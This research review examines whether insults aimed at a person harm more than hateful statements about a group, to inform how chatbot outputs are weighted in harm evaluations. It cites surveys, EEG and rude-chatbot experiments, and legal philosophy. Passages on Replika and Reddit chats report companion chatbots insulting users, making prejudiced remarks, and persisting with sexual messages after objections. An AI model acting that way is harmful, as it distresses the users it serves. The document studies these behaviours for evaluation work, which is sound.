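The best-known result in favour of treating personal attacks as worse comes from an older survey by Tynes and colleagues (2008) of 264 high school students aged 14 to 18. Being personally targeted by racial discrimination online was associated with more depression and anxiety, even after adjusting for offline discrimination, but seeing others targeted was not. According to Patel and Wang, about 70% of the students had seen racial discrimination online, and between 20% and 42%, depending on their race, had experienced it personally.

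This doesn't show that vicarious exposure is harmless. A sample of 264 students can be too small to detect a modest effect, particularly when most of them have had the experience and few are left for comparison. Nor does it show that the two effects differ, because one result can be statistically significant and the other not, even when the underlying effects are close.

Patel and Wang describe a much larger survey whose results suggest the opposite. Macaranas and colleagues (2023) used answers from 64,041 undergraduates about pandemic-related discrimination, online or offline. Vicarious discrimination predicted distress among both White students and students of color, while direct discrimination predicted it only among students of color. Patel and Wang also cite a study that followed African American and Latino adolescents for three years, in which both kinds of discrimination were associated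 with depression, anxiety and lower self-esteem.

*The consequences of perceived discrimination for psychological well-being* (Schmitt et al., 2014), a meta-analysis that pools 328 results covering 144,246 people, supports the idea that personal discrimination does more harm. People who perceived more discrimination had lower well-being, and the link was stronger for personal discrimination than for discrimination against their group. But "group discrimination" here means the perception that one's group is treated unfairly. People can hold that view without having recently read an attack on the group, so it's a poor stand-in for reading "Every [slur] is stupid."

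A smaller study has the same limitation. In *The impact of perceived ethnic discrimination on mental health*, adolescents who perceived either personal or group discrimination had more psychological problems. In a stepwise regression that included both measures, personal discrimination predicted aggression, trouble controlling anger, general distress and physical symptoms. Demographic factors predicted depression better than either kind of discrimination did. Stepwise regression keeps the stronger of two overlapping measures and may drop the other, so it tends to exaggerate the difference between them.

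### Why the surveys don't isolate the target

Even if the coefficient for individual exposure really is larger, the target might not be the reason, because the questions about the two exposures also differ in what was said. In Gibson and colleagues' survey, one individual item was "People have threatened me online with violence because of my race or ethnic group," while one vicarious item concerned people who "cracked jokes" about the group. A threat of violence would probably be worse than a joke whoever it was aimed at. Layug and colleagues' questions have the same problem to a lesser degree, covering harassment for one exposure and negative remarks or name-calling for the other.

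A fair comparison would keep the content the same and change only the target. "You are a stupid [slur]" and "Every [slur] is stupid" come close, as do a threat to the user and a threat to everyone in the user's group. None of these surveys asked about such pairs. An evaluator who multiplied the severity of all user-directed attacks by a ratio from the surveys would probably count threats twice, once in the severity score and again in the target weight.

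Participants in Layug and colleagues' study also reported less individual exposure (an average of 1.47 out of 5) than vicarious exposure (2.27). Because the average for individual exposure was so close to "never", its coefficient depends heavily on the few people who received a lot of abuse. They may have had a persistent harasser or been in a conflict that affected them in other ways, which is quite unlike receiving one unprompted insult from a chatbot.

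Because group attacks are more common, they could also do more harm in total while doing less each time. If the printed coefficients for depression were causal and came from one model, the average participant's individual exposure would add about 0.25 points of depression on the five-point scale, and their vicarious exposure would add 0.4 to 0.5 points. If the coefficients were causal but came from separate models, each type of exposure would add about 0.2 points after the correction above. In either case, a target weight shouldn't treat group statements as more severe just because people see a lot of them.

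All of these results are also correlational. Depressed people may remember more attacks, or be more likely to take an ambiguous remark personally. Time online could affect both exposure and distress, since people who post a lot see more racism, attract more personal abuse and may sleep less. The two exposures also overlap, because a racial slur aimed at one person demeans the group as well. The coefficient for individual exposure is best understood as the extra distress associated with being singled out, among people who usually see attacks on their group too.

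### Experiments on being attacked and watching others attacked

Experiments can deal with some of these problems because researchers randomly assign what each participant experiences. *The Immediate Effect of Discrimination on Mental Health* (Emmer, Dorn and Mata, 2024) combines 73 experiments with 12,097 participants in total. Discrimination worsened mental health by 0.30 standard deviations on average, a small to moderate effect. The effect was smaller when experimenters presented a single event (0.25) than when they presented discrimination as pervasive, meaning frequent and spread across many situations (0.55).

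Presseportal's *Discrimination Impairs Mental Health Directly and Indirectly*, a press release about the meta-analysis, reports that the largest effects came from experiments in which participants remembered a real incident or witnessed discrimination against others. Derogatory comments that an experimenter made to the participants had smaller effects. This difference casts some doubt on the assumption that personal attacks are worse.

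One fairly ordinary explanation is that ethics rules limit how badly an experimenter can treat a volunteer, and a mild remark from a stranger in a laboratory hurts less than the memory of a real humiliation. Many of those memories were presumably of personal attacks. Emmer and colleagues say that ethical limits probably led them to underestimate the harm of discrimination. Still, the finding counts against treating witnessed attacks as trivial. If a mild personal insult can do less harm than watching somebody else suffer a serious one, a fixed weight for personal attacks could rank the two in the wrong order.

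### Brain responses to insults with one's own name

One experiment came closer to changing only the target. Struiksma, De Mulder and Van Berkum (2022), in *Do People Get Used to Insulting Language?*, showed 79 female Dutch students short statements while recording electrical activity from the scalp (EEG) and sweating on the fingers (skin conductance). The statements were insults ("Linda is horrible"), compliments ("Linda is an angel") or neutral descriptions ("Linda is a student"). Half used the participant's own name, and half used the name of another woman who was supposedly also taking part in the study. The researchers attributed the statements to three fictional men.

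Each participant read 540 statements, including 90 insults about herself and 90 about the other woman. The insults were the same for both women, so the wording was matched, unlike in the surveys. Struiksma and colleagues expected insults to produce a stronger response than compliments, and the gap to be larger when the statement was about the participant.

The first prediction was partly right. About 200 to 250 milliseconds after the insulting word appeared, the brain response was 0.76 microvolts larger than for compliments, and it stayed larger through all the repetition. A later response, strongest from 350 to 450 milliseconds, was also larger for insults at first, but the difference had disappeared by the last third of the session. Struiksma and colleagues interpret the early response as automatic attention to the word and the later one as more deliberate processing.

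The second prediction failed, because neither difference depended on whose name was in the sentence. Skin conductance was no higher for insults than for compliments, even when the insult was about the participant. It was highest for the neutral statements. The researchers wonder whether sentences such as "Linda is a person" seemed odd among so many insults and compliments.

Statements of all three types still produced larger late brain responses and more skin conductance when they were about the participant. But using her name didn't increase the difference between her responses to insults and compliments. Struiksma and colleagues explicitly decline to draw the broader conclusion that it doesn't matter who is insulted.

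They attribute the responses mainly to the words themselves. In their view, a lifetime of use has given "idiot" a negative association, so people react as soon as they read it, before they have worked out whom the sentence is about. They call these responses "mini-slaps". If they are right, merely mentioning an insult could also set off the early response, but the experiment didn't include any mentions.

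There are good reasons not to set the target weight to 1 on this evidence. Participants knew that nobody was really being insulted, although a few said afterwards that they had felt insulted. They only had to read, which makes an effect of the target easier to miss. Some knew a person with the other woman's name, which may have weakened the contrast between the two targets. EEG also measures attention and processing in the first second, so it can't show whether someone is still upset that evening.

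The sentences also used names and never "you". The experiment compared showing Linda "Linda is horrible" with showing her "Paula is horrible". For chatbots, this resembles the difference between attacking the user and attacking Daniel. The experiment included no statements about groups, so it doesn't show how either insult would compare with "Every [slur] is stupid."

A better test would randomly assign people to read matched attacks on themselves, on another individual and on their group, in a conversation they believed to be real. Struiksma and colleagues suspect that research ethics would not allow insults that realistic. Khaleghipour and colleagues found that research on the targets of online hate includes few experiments of any kind and few studies that follow people over time. None of the studies described here involved an attack that came from a machine.

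### Who judges the harm, and how openly it is worded

Research on "direct" and "indirect" racist messages uses those terms for how explicit a message is, not whether it addresses the target as "you". But it does show that which attack seems worse can depend on who rates the severity.

Leets and Giles ran three studies that asked Asian Americans and people of other backgrounds how harmful racist messages aimed at Asian Americans were. In all three, Asian Americans rated explicit messages as less harmful than the other participants did, and indirect messages as more harmful.

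One possible explanation is that members of the target group are better at spotting veiled insults, and perhaps more used to open ones. But the in-group was always Asian American, so these studies can't separate membership of the target group from cultural habits of communication. Leets later tested a cultural explanation, that people in some cultures rely more on context and less on literal words. Asian Americans again found indirect racist statements the most harmful, while European, African and Hispanic Americans found direct ones the most disturbing. African and Hispanic Americans are also frequent targets of racism, so being a target doesn't by itself explain greater sensitivity to indirect statements.

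Raters from inside and outside a targeted group may disagree about how much worse one chatbot output is than another, even when both outputs have the same target. For example, "You are a stupid [slur]" and a backhanded compliment about how well the user speaks English both target the user. Raters from outside the user's group might rate the slur as far more severe, while raters from inside it might see a much smaller gap. Applying the same target weight to both outputs would not resolve this disagreement.

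## Whether an insult from an AI system hurts in the same way

The surveys of online racism covered attacks by people. An evaluator who bases a target weight on these surveys assumes that "You are a stupid [slur]" does similar damage when a chatbot writes it. Small experiments and users' own posts and reviews provide some evidence that rude machines upset people, but none of it compares an attack on the user with an attack on somebody else or on a group.

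### What changes when the attacker is a machine

There are good reasons to expect a chatbot's insult to hurt less than a person's. It doesn't reveal that another person despises the user. In a private chat, nobody else sees the humiliation, although some chatbots post publicly, as Microsoft's Tay did when it made racist comments on social media. The user can also close the app, while a classmate or colleague is harder to avoid.

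These reasons don't hold for everyone. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, studied reviews of Replika, a companion app that acts as a friend or romantic partner. Some reviewers believed that human employees were typing the messages. Another had downloaded the app because they were anxious and needed to vent. People who rely on such an app may put up with a lot before they stop using it.

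Attachment could also make an insult worse. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* that intimacy, personalization and long-term memory may increase the harm, though they didn't measure this. An insult from a system that knows about a user's divorce can be more specific than one from a stranger. Timing matters too, because some users are already hurt when the conversation starts. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) note that people increasingly turn to AI for support after a rude comment or a rejection.

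It is hard to predict who would be most vulnerable. People who need social contact tend to see machines as more human, according to research reviewed in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025). But chronic loneliness can make people distrustful and less motivated to connect, which may lead them to see machines as less human.

*Applying a Text-Based Affective Dialogue System in Psychological Research* (Skowron, Rank and colleagues, 2014) describes two competing psychological theories of how people react to artificial systems. In the first, people respond socially to anything that gives enough social cues, such as using words and filling a human role. For example, they are polite to computers and apply gender stereotypes to them. In the second, people react less strongly to a system they know is artificial, because it falls below a threshold of social influence.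 Players in bargaining games react much less negatively to a computer than to a person, which supports the second theory.

### Experiments on rude chatbots and robots

The most direct test is a Leiden University bachelor's thesis, *Does it matter who is rude?* (Ludlage, 2026), in which 104 people chatted for about four minutes with a partner who was either polite or rude. Some were told their partner was a chatbot and others that it was another participant, but every partner was the language model GPT-5-mini. The rude version was dismissive and challenged what people wrote, but was instructed not to use slurs, threats or hateful content.

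Afterwards, participants rated 12 emotions from 1 to 5. Negative affect is the average of the six unpleasant ones, including anger.

| Supposed partner | Measure | Polite | Rude | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Negative affect | 1.75 | 2.65 | 0.90 |
| Human | Negative affect | 1.79 | 3.20 | 1.41 |
| Chatbot | Anger | 1.49 | 2.64 | 1.15 |
| Human | Anger | 1.58 | 3.65 | 2.07 |

Rudeness upset people who thought they were talking to a chatbot. Their negative affect rose by about one standard deviation, which is a large effect for a four-minute chat. This rise was 64% as large as the rise among people who thought their partner was human.

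Ludlage concludes that tone matters much more than who people think they are talking to. The evidence for the effect of tone is good, but a substantial effect of the partner's supposed identity is still possible. The difference between how much rudeness from a supposed person and rudeness from a supposed chatbot increased negative affect wasn't statistically significant (p = .121), but a rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published figures, runs from −0.14 to 1.15 points. Rudeness from a chatbot could therefore hurt as much as rudeness from a person, or much less.

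The gap was significant for anger (p = .034), but anger was one of 12 emotions tested separately, and a joint test of all 12 showed no significant difference in how people reacted to rudeness from the two partners (p = .497).

The study's design also makes the human and chatbot conditions harder to compare. Of the 44 people with a supposedly human partner, 10 said unprompted that they doubted it was human, which would tend to shrink any difference between the conditions. The "human" also typed with realistic delays, and the chatbot didn't. The analysis covered only people who completed the study, 45 in the rude conditions and 59 in the polite ones. That imbalance could be chance, but if people abandoned the rude chats, the results leave out some of those who minded the rudeness most.

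Several people found the rude chatbot funny or "sassy". A language model summarized participants' comments about the rude "human", and those summaries include no such amusement. This suggests that some people treat a machine's rudeness as a performance.

*A Robot's Expressive Language Affects Human Strategy and Perceptions* (Roth, Reig and colleagues, 2019) reports an earlier experiment in which 40 people played a strategy game against Pepper, a humanoid robot. In each of 35 rounds, the player chose one of eight gates, each with a reward, a penalty and a stated chance of meeting a guard. Pepper made encouraging remarks to half the players and discouraging remarks to the other half, regardless of how well they played. Many of the remarks differed by only a word, such as "I have to say you are a great player" and "I have to say you are a terrible player."

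Players who heard the discouraging remarks were less happy afterwards (p = .037) and liked the activity less. Roth and colleagues also report that these players chose less rationally. Their measure of rationality is 0 for a player who picks gates at random and rises as the player favours the better gates more consistently. It was 0.51 with discouragement and 0.58 with encouragement.

The result for rationality is much weaker than the one for mood. The researchers give no significance test for the difference, and about as many discouraged players beat the robot (16 of 20) as encouraged ones (15 of 20). Some participants also played a second session in which Pepper switched to the opposite kind of remark:

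| Order of remarks | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| Discouraging, then encouraging | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Encouraging, then discouraging | 0.23 | 0.30 |

Both groups improved in the second session, whichever kind of remark they heard then. The group that started with discouragement scored higher in both sessions, by more than twice the 0.07 difference in the main experiment. Differences between the players, rather than the robot's remarks, could easily explain the main result.

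The study had no silent or neutral robot, so it's also unclear how much of the difference in mood came from criticism and how much from praise. It had no human opponent for comparison either. In interviews, one player disliked the remarks but said, "that's the way it was programmed so I can't blame it." Another said, "It kept making me doubt myself." A player could presumably excuse the robot and still doubt themselves because of what it said.

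A machine's tone also affected people in other experiments. Skowron and colleagues report that users' emotions shifted to match their chatbot's positive or negative tone, even though they knew it was artificial. *The Dynamics of Emotional Chats with Bots* (2014) describes an experiment in which people used more anger-related words and fewer positive ones with a negative chatbot than with a positive one, but didn't retaliate. UCLA Anderson Review reports that in a much larger experiment, with more than 1,200 participants, people were less angry after talking to a chatbot that expressed empathy than after talking to one that didn't.

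People's beliefs about who they are talking to can still change the effect. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert et al. (2026) found that the AI had this advantage only when it was labelled as human. That result concerns friendly conversation, so it doesn't show how much an AI label would soften an insult.

### Being ignored by a machine

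People can feel rejected without being insulted. *Mobile Health Interventions* summarizes an experiment by Zadro and colleagues in which participants played a game of catch on a computer with two other characters. Some received the ball only once or twice at the start. They felt angrier than players who received it regularly, and had a lower sense of belonging, self-esteem, control and meaning. This happened even when they knew that they were playing against a computer and that the other characters followed a script.

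This is probably the best evidence that a machine can hurt someone without hostile intent. But the effect doesn't appear in every setting. When Skowron and colleagues had a chatbot partly exclude one person from a three-way conversation, neither that person's emotional reactions nor their opinion of the system differed significantly, perhaps because the exclusion was only partial.

*Beyond Attention* (2025) reports an experiment in which a robot excluded people from an interaction. The participants felt excluded, and this feeling accounted for the effect on their psychological needs but not for changes in mood. Measuring only mood could therefore miss part of the harm.

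### Abuse by companion apps

The worst examples of abuse come from real use rather than experiments. Zhang and colleagues collected 35,390 posts and conversation excerpts that 10,149 Replika users shared on Reddit between 2017 and 2023. Two researchers coded a random sample of 2,000, and the language model GPT-4o coded the rest.

The insults to users included "You're worthless", "You're a failure" and "You can't even get a girlfriend." One user swore back after being called a failure. Another gave Replika a thumbs-down during a role-play, and it replied with a string of obscenities.

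Verbal abuse made up 658 of 10,314 harmful instances (6.4%), or 1.9% of all excerpts. The category includes abuse of other people as well as users, so the number directed at users must be somewhat lower. A separate category for biased opinions, such as prejudiced remarks about gay or autistic people, had 314 instances. Disregard for the user's feelings was more common than either, with 1,358. In one case, a user said their daughter had been bullied, and Replika started talking about it being Monday.

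The counts are probably too high, even for this collection. The human coders found harm in 454 of 2,000 randomly sampled excerpts, or 22.7%, but the final figure for the whole collection was 29.3%, so GPT-4o apparently flagged more than the researchers would have.

Zhang and colleagues also distinguish harm that the chatbot starts from harm that the user starts, which matters for insults that users request, but they don't break down the 658 cases of verbal abuse this way. Many posts gave no sign of how the user felt, so the count doesn't measure how much Replika's words hurt.

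The app-store reviews contain more about users' reactions, but they concern sexual harassment, not insults. Namvarpour and colleagues started with 154,315 Google Play reviews, removed the very short and longer ones, and kept 35,105 with negative sentiment. A language model and human checkers then identified 800 complaints of sexual harassment.

In 177 of these, Replika had persisted with sexual behaviour, often after the user objected. In 85, safety features, such as the option to downvote a message or choose a non-romantic relationship, had failed. Reviewers described disgust, panic attacks and sleepless nights, and one wrote that the app had "traumatized" them. These reactions are strong evidence that unwanted messages from a machine can cause serious distress, but weaker evidence about insults, because sexual advances raise different fears. Some reviewers also thought Replika was watching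 them through their camera.

Complaints reached their highest share of monthly reviews, just under 3%, in December 2022, when the app extended erotic selfies from female to male avatars. They fell after the developers restricted sexual features. News coverage may have encouraged some complaints, but the pattern suggests that the company's decisions contributed heavily to them.

### Who starts the abuse

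A chatbot can also become abusive because the user is abusive. In *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) studied more than 30,000 chatbot conversations that people posted as screenshots on Reddit. They scored each message with OpenAI's moderation model and found no significant difference between users and chatbots in average harassment scores (p = 0.49). The scores reflect neither severity nor target, so this result doesn't show that chatbots and users insulted each other equally badly. For example, a chatbot playing a villain who insults another character could score as high as one insulting the user.

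Chu and colleagues say that users overwhelmingly start the harmful exchanges. For harassment, their counts support this less clearly. They recorded where in each conversation the user and the chatbot first crossed a high threshold:

| Position in the screenshot | Users | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 | 827 | 679 |
| Turn 2 | 529 | 780 |
| Turn 3 | 373 | 613 |
| Turn 4 | 218 | 267 |
| Total | 1,947 | 2,339 |

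Users were ahead only in the first turn. The person who posts a screenshot also chooses where it starts, so the first visible insult may be a reply to an earlier one.

When users sent harassing messages, chatbots played along about 45% of the time and rarely refused. Playing along might mean joining in a joke that the user was enjoying. Such an exchange is closer to a requested insult than to an unprompted attack, but an evaluator may not see enough of the conversation in a short screenshot to tell which it was.

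### What complaints and shared chats leave out

People don't share a random selection of their conversations. Suppose only one Replika chat in a thousand contained verbal abuse, but users were 19 times as likely to post an abusive chat as an ordinary one. Verbal abuse would then make up about 1.9% of the posts, the share Zhang and colleagues found. The true rate could be higher or lower, because nobody knows how much more likely people are to share abuse.

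Selection also distorts estimates of how much abuse hurts, in both directions. Negative reviews come from people who were upset enough to complain, while someone who laughed at the same message had no reason to write one. On Reddit, users may post an exchange because it is funny, and a user who felt deeply humiliated might not post it at all. When Chu and colleagues grouped the replies to harmful screenshots by topic, humour and entertainment was the most common theme, with over 25% of topics, but those replies came from onlookers.

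The method of collection can also miss important cases. Namvarpour and colleagues excluded reviews of more than 68 tokens (words or parts of words) to save money, which probably removed some of the most detailed accounts. Humans checked only the reviews that the language model had flagged, so the study left out any complaints the model missed. All three collections end in 2023, when companion apps ran on much weaker models, so the rates of abuse in them are a poor guide to current systems. Users' reactions to being insulted may have changed less.

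### What carries over from human attackers

The human evidence on immediate reactions transfers best to insults from an AI system. People can feel angry or distressed when a machine is hostile to them, even if they know it is a machine. The EEG researchers suggested that people respond to an insulting word before they work out whom it concerns. If so, part of that response may not depend on who wrote the word either.

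Links between online racism and depression are much harder to apply to AI insults. A human attacker may come back, encourage others to join in or recognize the target offline. A single insult from a customer-service chatbot carries none of these risks. A companion chatbot that repeatedly belittles a daily user is a closer match, but none of these studies measured how such abuse affects users over months.

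Threats are another poor fit, because a chatbot normally can't carry out violence. Users may still be frightened if they believe it can. One Replika reviewer reported feeling unsafe at night after the app said it would chase them.

The survey ratios between personal and group attacks apply to chatbots only if coming from a chatbot changes the harm of both by the same proportion. Suppose that, among humans, a personal attack does twice as much harm as a group statement. If both do 64% as much harm when they come from a chatbot, the ratio is still 2. If the reduction applies only to the personal attack, because the user knows the machine feels no contempt for them, the ratio falls to 1.28. If it applies only to the group statement, because the user is so attached to the chatbot that its personal attacks hurt as much as a human's, the ratio rises to about 3.1. An experiment with matched insults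 would also have to vary whether they seemed to come from a chatbot or a person to find out which case is closest.

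## Harm from statements that address no one in particular

A claim about a whole group can harm people outside the conversation. A reader can believe it, repeat it, and act on it against people who have never used the chatbot. If a chatbot privately calls a user stupid, nobody else thinks less of that user. An evaluator who relies on the surveys of individual and vicarious exposure would miss this difference, and might give "Every [slur] is stupid" a lower weight than "You are a stupid [slur]".

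A group statement can do harm in three ways:

- **Distress:** members of the group read it and feel hurt or afraid.
- **Changed attitudes:** other readers come to think worse of the group.
- **Lost standing:** members of the group can no longer count on others to treat them as equals.

Of the harms a statement about a group can cause, only distress requires a member of the group to read it. Janet Ruscher's overview of the psychology, *Hate Speech* (2024), describes how hate speech can legitimize discrimination and promote hatred even when the people it attacks never encounter it. This is the best argument against automatically ranking statements about groups below personal attacks, but its strength depends on how large these wider effects are.

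### What the experiments found

Madriaza, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Exposure to hate in online and traditional media*, reviewed 55 studies published up to 2021. The studies supplied 101 effect sizes for 43 outcomes, from depression to hate crime.

The review covers people who come across hateful content and excludes studies of direct victims. It can therefore show that such content harms bystanders, but not whether a personal attack would have harmed them more. It also counts abuse of an individual as hate speech if the abuse expresses contempt for their group, so some participants may have seen an attack on another person rather than a statement about a group.

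These are the pooled results of the experiments. An effect (d) of 1 means the people who saw hateful content differed on average from the comparison group by one standard deviation.

| Outcome | Experiments | Participants | Effect (d) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative attitudes towards the group | 8 | 1,803 | 0.41 | 0.005 to 0.82 |
| Negative stereotypes of the group | 9 | 1,932 | 0.28 | −0.02 to 0.59 |
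| Trust between groups | 2 | 248 | −0.31 | −0.56 to −0.06 |
| Depressive symptoms | 2 | 187 | 1.11 | 0.80 to 1.42 |
| Aversion to the content | 2 | 239 | 0.03 | −1.22 to 1.28 |

The result for negative attitudes seems to support the argument about other readers. The effect size was 0.41, which means the average person who saw hateful content had more negative attitudes than about 66% of those who didn't. In seven of the eight experiments, the participants weren't specifically members of a minority, so this is mostly evidence about people outside the targeted group.

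But the result is fragile. When Madriaza and colleagues removed a single experiment with 96 participants, the effect fell to 0.19 and its confidence interval included zero. They also found signs of publication bias, so studies with weak or opposite results may be missing. A standard correction, which adds hypothetical missing studies, changed the effect to −0.11. That correction is unreliable with so few studies, and the reviewers cite advice to use it only with ten or more. Still, the experiments don't establish that hateful content generally makes readers more prejudiced.

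The effect may also depend heavily on the setting. The review's prediction interval, the range in which the true effect of a similar new study would probably fall, runs from −1.05 to 1.88. Some readers may react against hate speech. In one experiment with 75 people, exposure to it reduced the intention to discriminate (d = −0.47).

Evidence about behaviour is more limited. Two studies of online comments found that hateful comments tended to attract more hateful comments (d = 0.51), but neither adequately ruled out other explanations. Two studies that compared geographic areas found no link between online hate and hate crimes (d = −0.02). In two experiments, exposure had no significant effect on support for political violence.

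### How much weight two studies can bear

An effect of 1.11 on depressive symptoms is very large. The average exposed participant would have more symptoms than about 87% of the comparison group. The average effect on mental health in Emmer and colleagues' experiments on discrimination was only 0.30. The outcomes differ somewhat, but hateful media content is unlikely to be nearly four times as harmful as the discrimination in those experiments.

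The two depression experiments also differ a lot from each other. One exposed Black Americans to racist content on social media. The other, a thesis study of 69 gay and straight men, used content about sexual orientation from traditional media and didn't randomly assign participants. Their results were similar, but we can't learn much from two studies about how much the effect varies elsewhere.

The published confidence intervals largely don't account for that problem. A rough correction is to assume that true effects vary between settings as much as the review estimated for its five correlational studies of depression, a standard deviation of about 0.27. The interval for depressive symptoms would then widen to about 0.6 to 1.6 and still exclude zero, but the interval for trust would become about −0.75 to 0.14, which includes zero.

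The depression result is reasonable evidence that hateful content can make some people feel worse, but poor evidence of how much worse. The correlational studies suggest a smaller association (d = 0.27), and exposure may not have caused all of it.

Another weakness of the trust result is that both experiments, one with Muslim Americans and one with non-Muslims, come from the same doctoral thesis. They fit the idea that hateful content damages relations between groups, but another research team would need to repeat them before anyone based a weight on them.

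The effect on aversion was tiny, but its confidence interval is wide enough to include a very large effect in either direction, so it doesn't show that people are indifferent to hate speech. The reviewers suggest that people may be used to such content, which would help explain why it spreads. They also acknowledge that the studies of emotional reactions mainly involved people who weren't from minorities. A lack of disgust among those participants wouldn't show that the people under attack feel none.

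A survey of 602 online game players aged 13 to 25 points to the same difference between readers. In *Hate speech and hate-based harassment in online games*, Wells, Romhányi and Steinkuehler (2025) concluded that players who weren't direct targets were more accepting of hate speech and harassment. The players were mostly students recruited through schools and universities, so the finding may not apply to other people, but it is a reason not to judge harm by how calmly onlookers react.

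### Damage to a group's public standing

In *Dignity and Defamation*, a set of lectures, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron defends laws against what he prefers to call group defamation, meaning public denials that the members of a group are equal members of society. The philosophical case for taking statements about groups seriously doesn't depend on whether they cause distress.

He describes three ways of doing this. The first is a false factual claim, such as that members of a group are typically criminals. The second is a degrading description, such as a poster that depicts Black people as apes. The third is a notice such as "Christians only", which degrades Jews by excluding them. None of these needs to name or address anyone. The harm still falls on individuals, because each member of the group has to live with the lower status the statement assigns to the group.

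Waldron separates this harm from offense. He is concerned with people's dignity, meaning their basic social standing, rather than their hurt feelings. He would protect Muslims from the published claim that all Muslims are terrorists, but not from criticism of Islam, however painful. On this account, an evaluator can't measure the harm of a statement about a group just by asking readers how upset they are.

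Waldron wants to protect assurance, people's confidence that others will treat them justly as they go about their lives. He compares it to street lighting, which is there for everyone and benefits each person individually. People can usually take assurance for granted, so nobody has to put up a sign saying "Muslims welcome". But taking it for granted also makes it fragile. A few hostile signs can make someone wonder what will happen when they go out with their family. Bigots also learn from such signs that others share their views, which can help them organize.

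These arguments could justify weighting a group statement more heavily than a personal insult. Waldron grants that spoken words can wound, citing Charles Lawrence's 1990 article on racist speech on campus. But he is more concerned about printed or posted words than about slurs shouted in anger, because published words become part of people's surroundings. A poster saying "Every [slur] is stupid" would worry him more than one person drunkenly calling another "a stupid [slur]".

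A chatbot's reply is written, like the poster, but usually only one person sees it, and it disappears from view when they close the chat. Bigots can't learn from it how many of their neighbours agree with them. A member of the targeted group who receives it may lose some confidence in the chatbot or its developer, but has little reason to conclude that other people in town are hostile. If the user posts a screenshot, the same words become public and Waldron's argument applies much better.

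The argument also needs evidence that visible hatred reduces assurance. Waldron mentions people who still spoke in hushed voices about a cross burned nearby years before, but such stories don't show how common the effect is. A review of his later book, *The Harm in Hate Speech*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes his method as relying mainly on plausible moral intuitions rather than a systematic theory. The closest experimental evidence is mixed. Trust between groups fell in the two thesis experiments. Three other experiments found no significant effect on how much discrimination minority participants perceived, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an important effect.

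In *Dignity, Harm, and Hate Speech*, Simpson (2013) makes a broader objection. He accepts that social hierarchies based on race or religion harm people, but argues that neither Waldron nor the legal scholar Steven Heyman gives good reason to think that hate speech creates or sustains them. Hate speech might instead be a symptom of a hierarchy that has other causes, such as unequal treatment at work. Removing hate speech would then leave most of the harm in place.

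Waldron can partly avoid this objection. He says he isn't trying to prove hate speech laws reduce discrimination or violence. Their immediate purpose is to protect people's public standing from attack, and a sign saying "Christians only" attacks it whether or not any shop turns Jews away. But anyone who assigns a number to this harm still has to estimate how much standing people lose, and Simpson's objection is a good reason not to assume the loss is large.

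### Racial insults aimed at a person

Other legal scholars focus on the harm of being insulted face to face. *Words Still Wound* (Motala, 2021) builds on Richard Delgado's 1982 proposal that people should be able to sue over racial insults. Delgado argued that a racial insult violates a person's dignity because race is central to how people see themselves, and that this violation justifies compensation even if the victim can't prove emotional harm.

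Motala defines racial insults as private, face-to-face speech that demeans someone because of their race, color, ethnicity or national origin. In her hypothetical example, another driver calls a Black woman a slur in a car park, in front of the woman's young child. Weeks later, the woman is still going over the incident, withdrawn and doing badly at work. The example illustrates how the harm could happen, not how often it does.

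This argument supports a high weight for "You are a stupid [slur]", which is severe partly because it attacks a group as well as the user. Motala argues that a racial insult is worse than an ordinary one because it draws on a history of oppression and condemns the whole group along with the individual. "You are an idiot" singles out the user just as clearly but does neither of these things.

A slur aimed at a user who belongs to a group may be worse than a similarly worded statement about the group, since it demeans the group and also singles out a member. But that doesn't justify target weights that rank every personal attack above every group statement. Telling a user that people of their ethnicity are subhuman could easily be worse than calling the user an idiot.

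Motala also quotes Mari Matsuda, who argued that victims of racist speech become "stateless persons" when a community tolerates it. They must either identify with a community that promotes racist speech or accept that the community doesn't include them. Matsuda is concerned with how institutions respond as well as what the speaker says. A company that knows its chatbot insults members of a group and doesn't fix it could similarly signal to them that they don't belong. The personal insult and the damage to public standing would then be hard to separate.

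Rae Langton distinguishes propaganda from words that wound, but the same sentence can do either, depending on who reads it. "Every [slur] is stupid" may wound a user who belongs to the group and act as propaganda for one who doesn't. Simpson makes a related point using the philosopher J. L. Austin's distinction between the words someone utters, the act they perform in uttering them (such as threatening), and the effects that follow. A label based only on a sentence's grammar describes the words but may miss the act and the effects.

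### What the law requires

US law gives special weight to whether speech is directed at a particular person. In *Chaplinsky v. New Hampshire* (1942), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had called a city official a racketeer and a fascist to his face. It held that the Constitution doesn't protect "fighting words", whose mere utterance injures someone or tends to provoke an immediate breach of the peace.

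In *Cohen v. California* (1971), the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man who had gone into a courthouse wearing a jacket with an obscene slogan against the military draft. One reason was that nobody there could reasonably have taken the slogan as a direct personal insult. Another was that people who disliked it could look away.

Many other democracies restrict speech that attacks a group without addressing any of its members. The table below lists examples Waldron cites from Germany, Denmark and Britain. Its last column shows which kind of harm each rule most closely concerns.

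| Law | What it covers | Closest kind of harm |
|---|---|---|
| US fighting-words doctrine | Words to a hearer that inflict injury or tend to provoke immediate violence | Distress to the person addressed |
| British Public Order Act 1986 | Threatening, abusive or insulting words meant or likely to stir up racial hatred | Changed attitudes in others |
| German Penal Code, section 130 | Attacks on human dignity that insult, malign or defame part of the population | Lost standing |
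| Danish Penal Code, section 266b | Statements that threaten, insult or degrade a group because of race, color or origin | Distress and lost standing |

These laws have limits too. Ruscher notes that Britain's law on stirring up religious hatred doesn't ban criticism or expressions of dislike. A Dutch court acquitted the politician Geert Wilders of anti-Muslim hate speech partly because politicians need to be able to state the ideas they might act on in office.

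The United States once had a similar approach to group libel. In *Beauharnais v. Illinois* (1952), the Supreme Court narrowly upheld the conviction of a white supremacist who had handed out leaflets accusing Black people of rape, robbery and other crimes. Justice Black objected that criminal libel had always concerned attacks against individuals, "not against huge groups". Waldron objects that this gives more protection to a libel that defames more people. He also cites an 1868 New Hampshire case about a company of soldiers accused of cowardice. The court thought that perhaps no individual soldier could sue, but that an attack on the whole company could disturb public order at least as much as an attack on one man.

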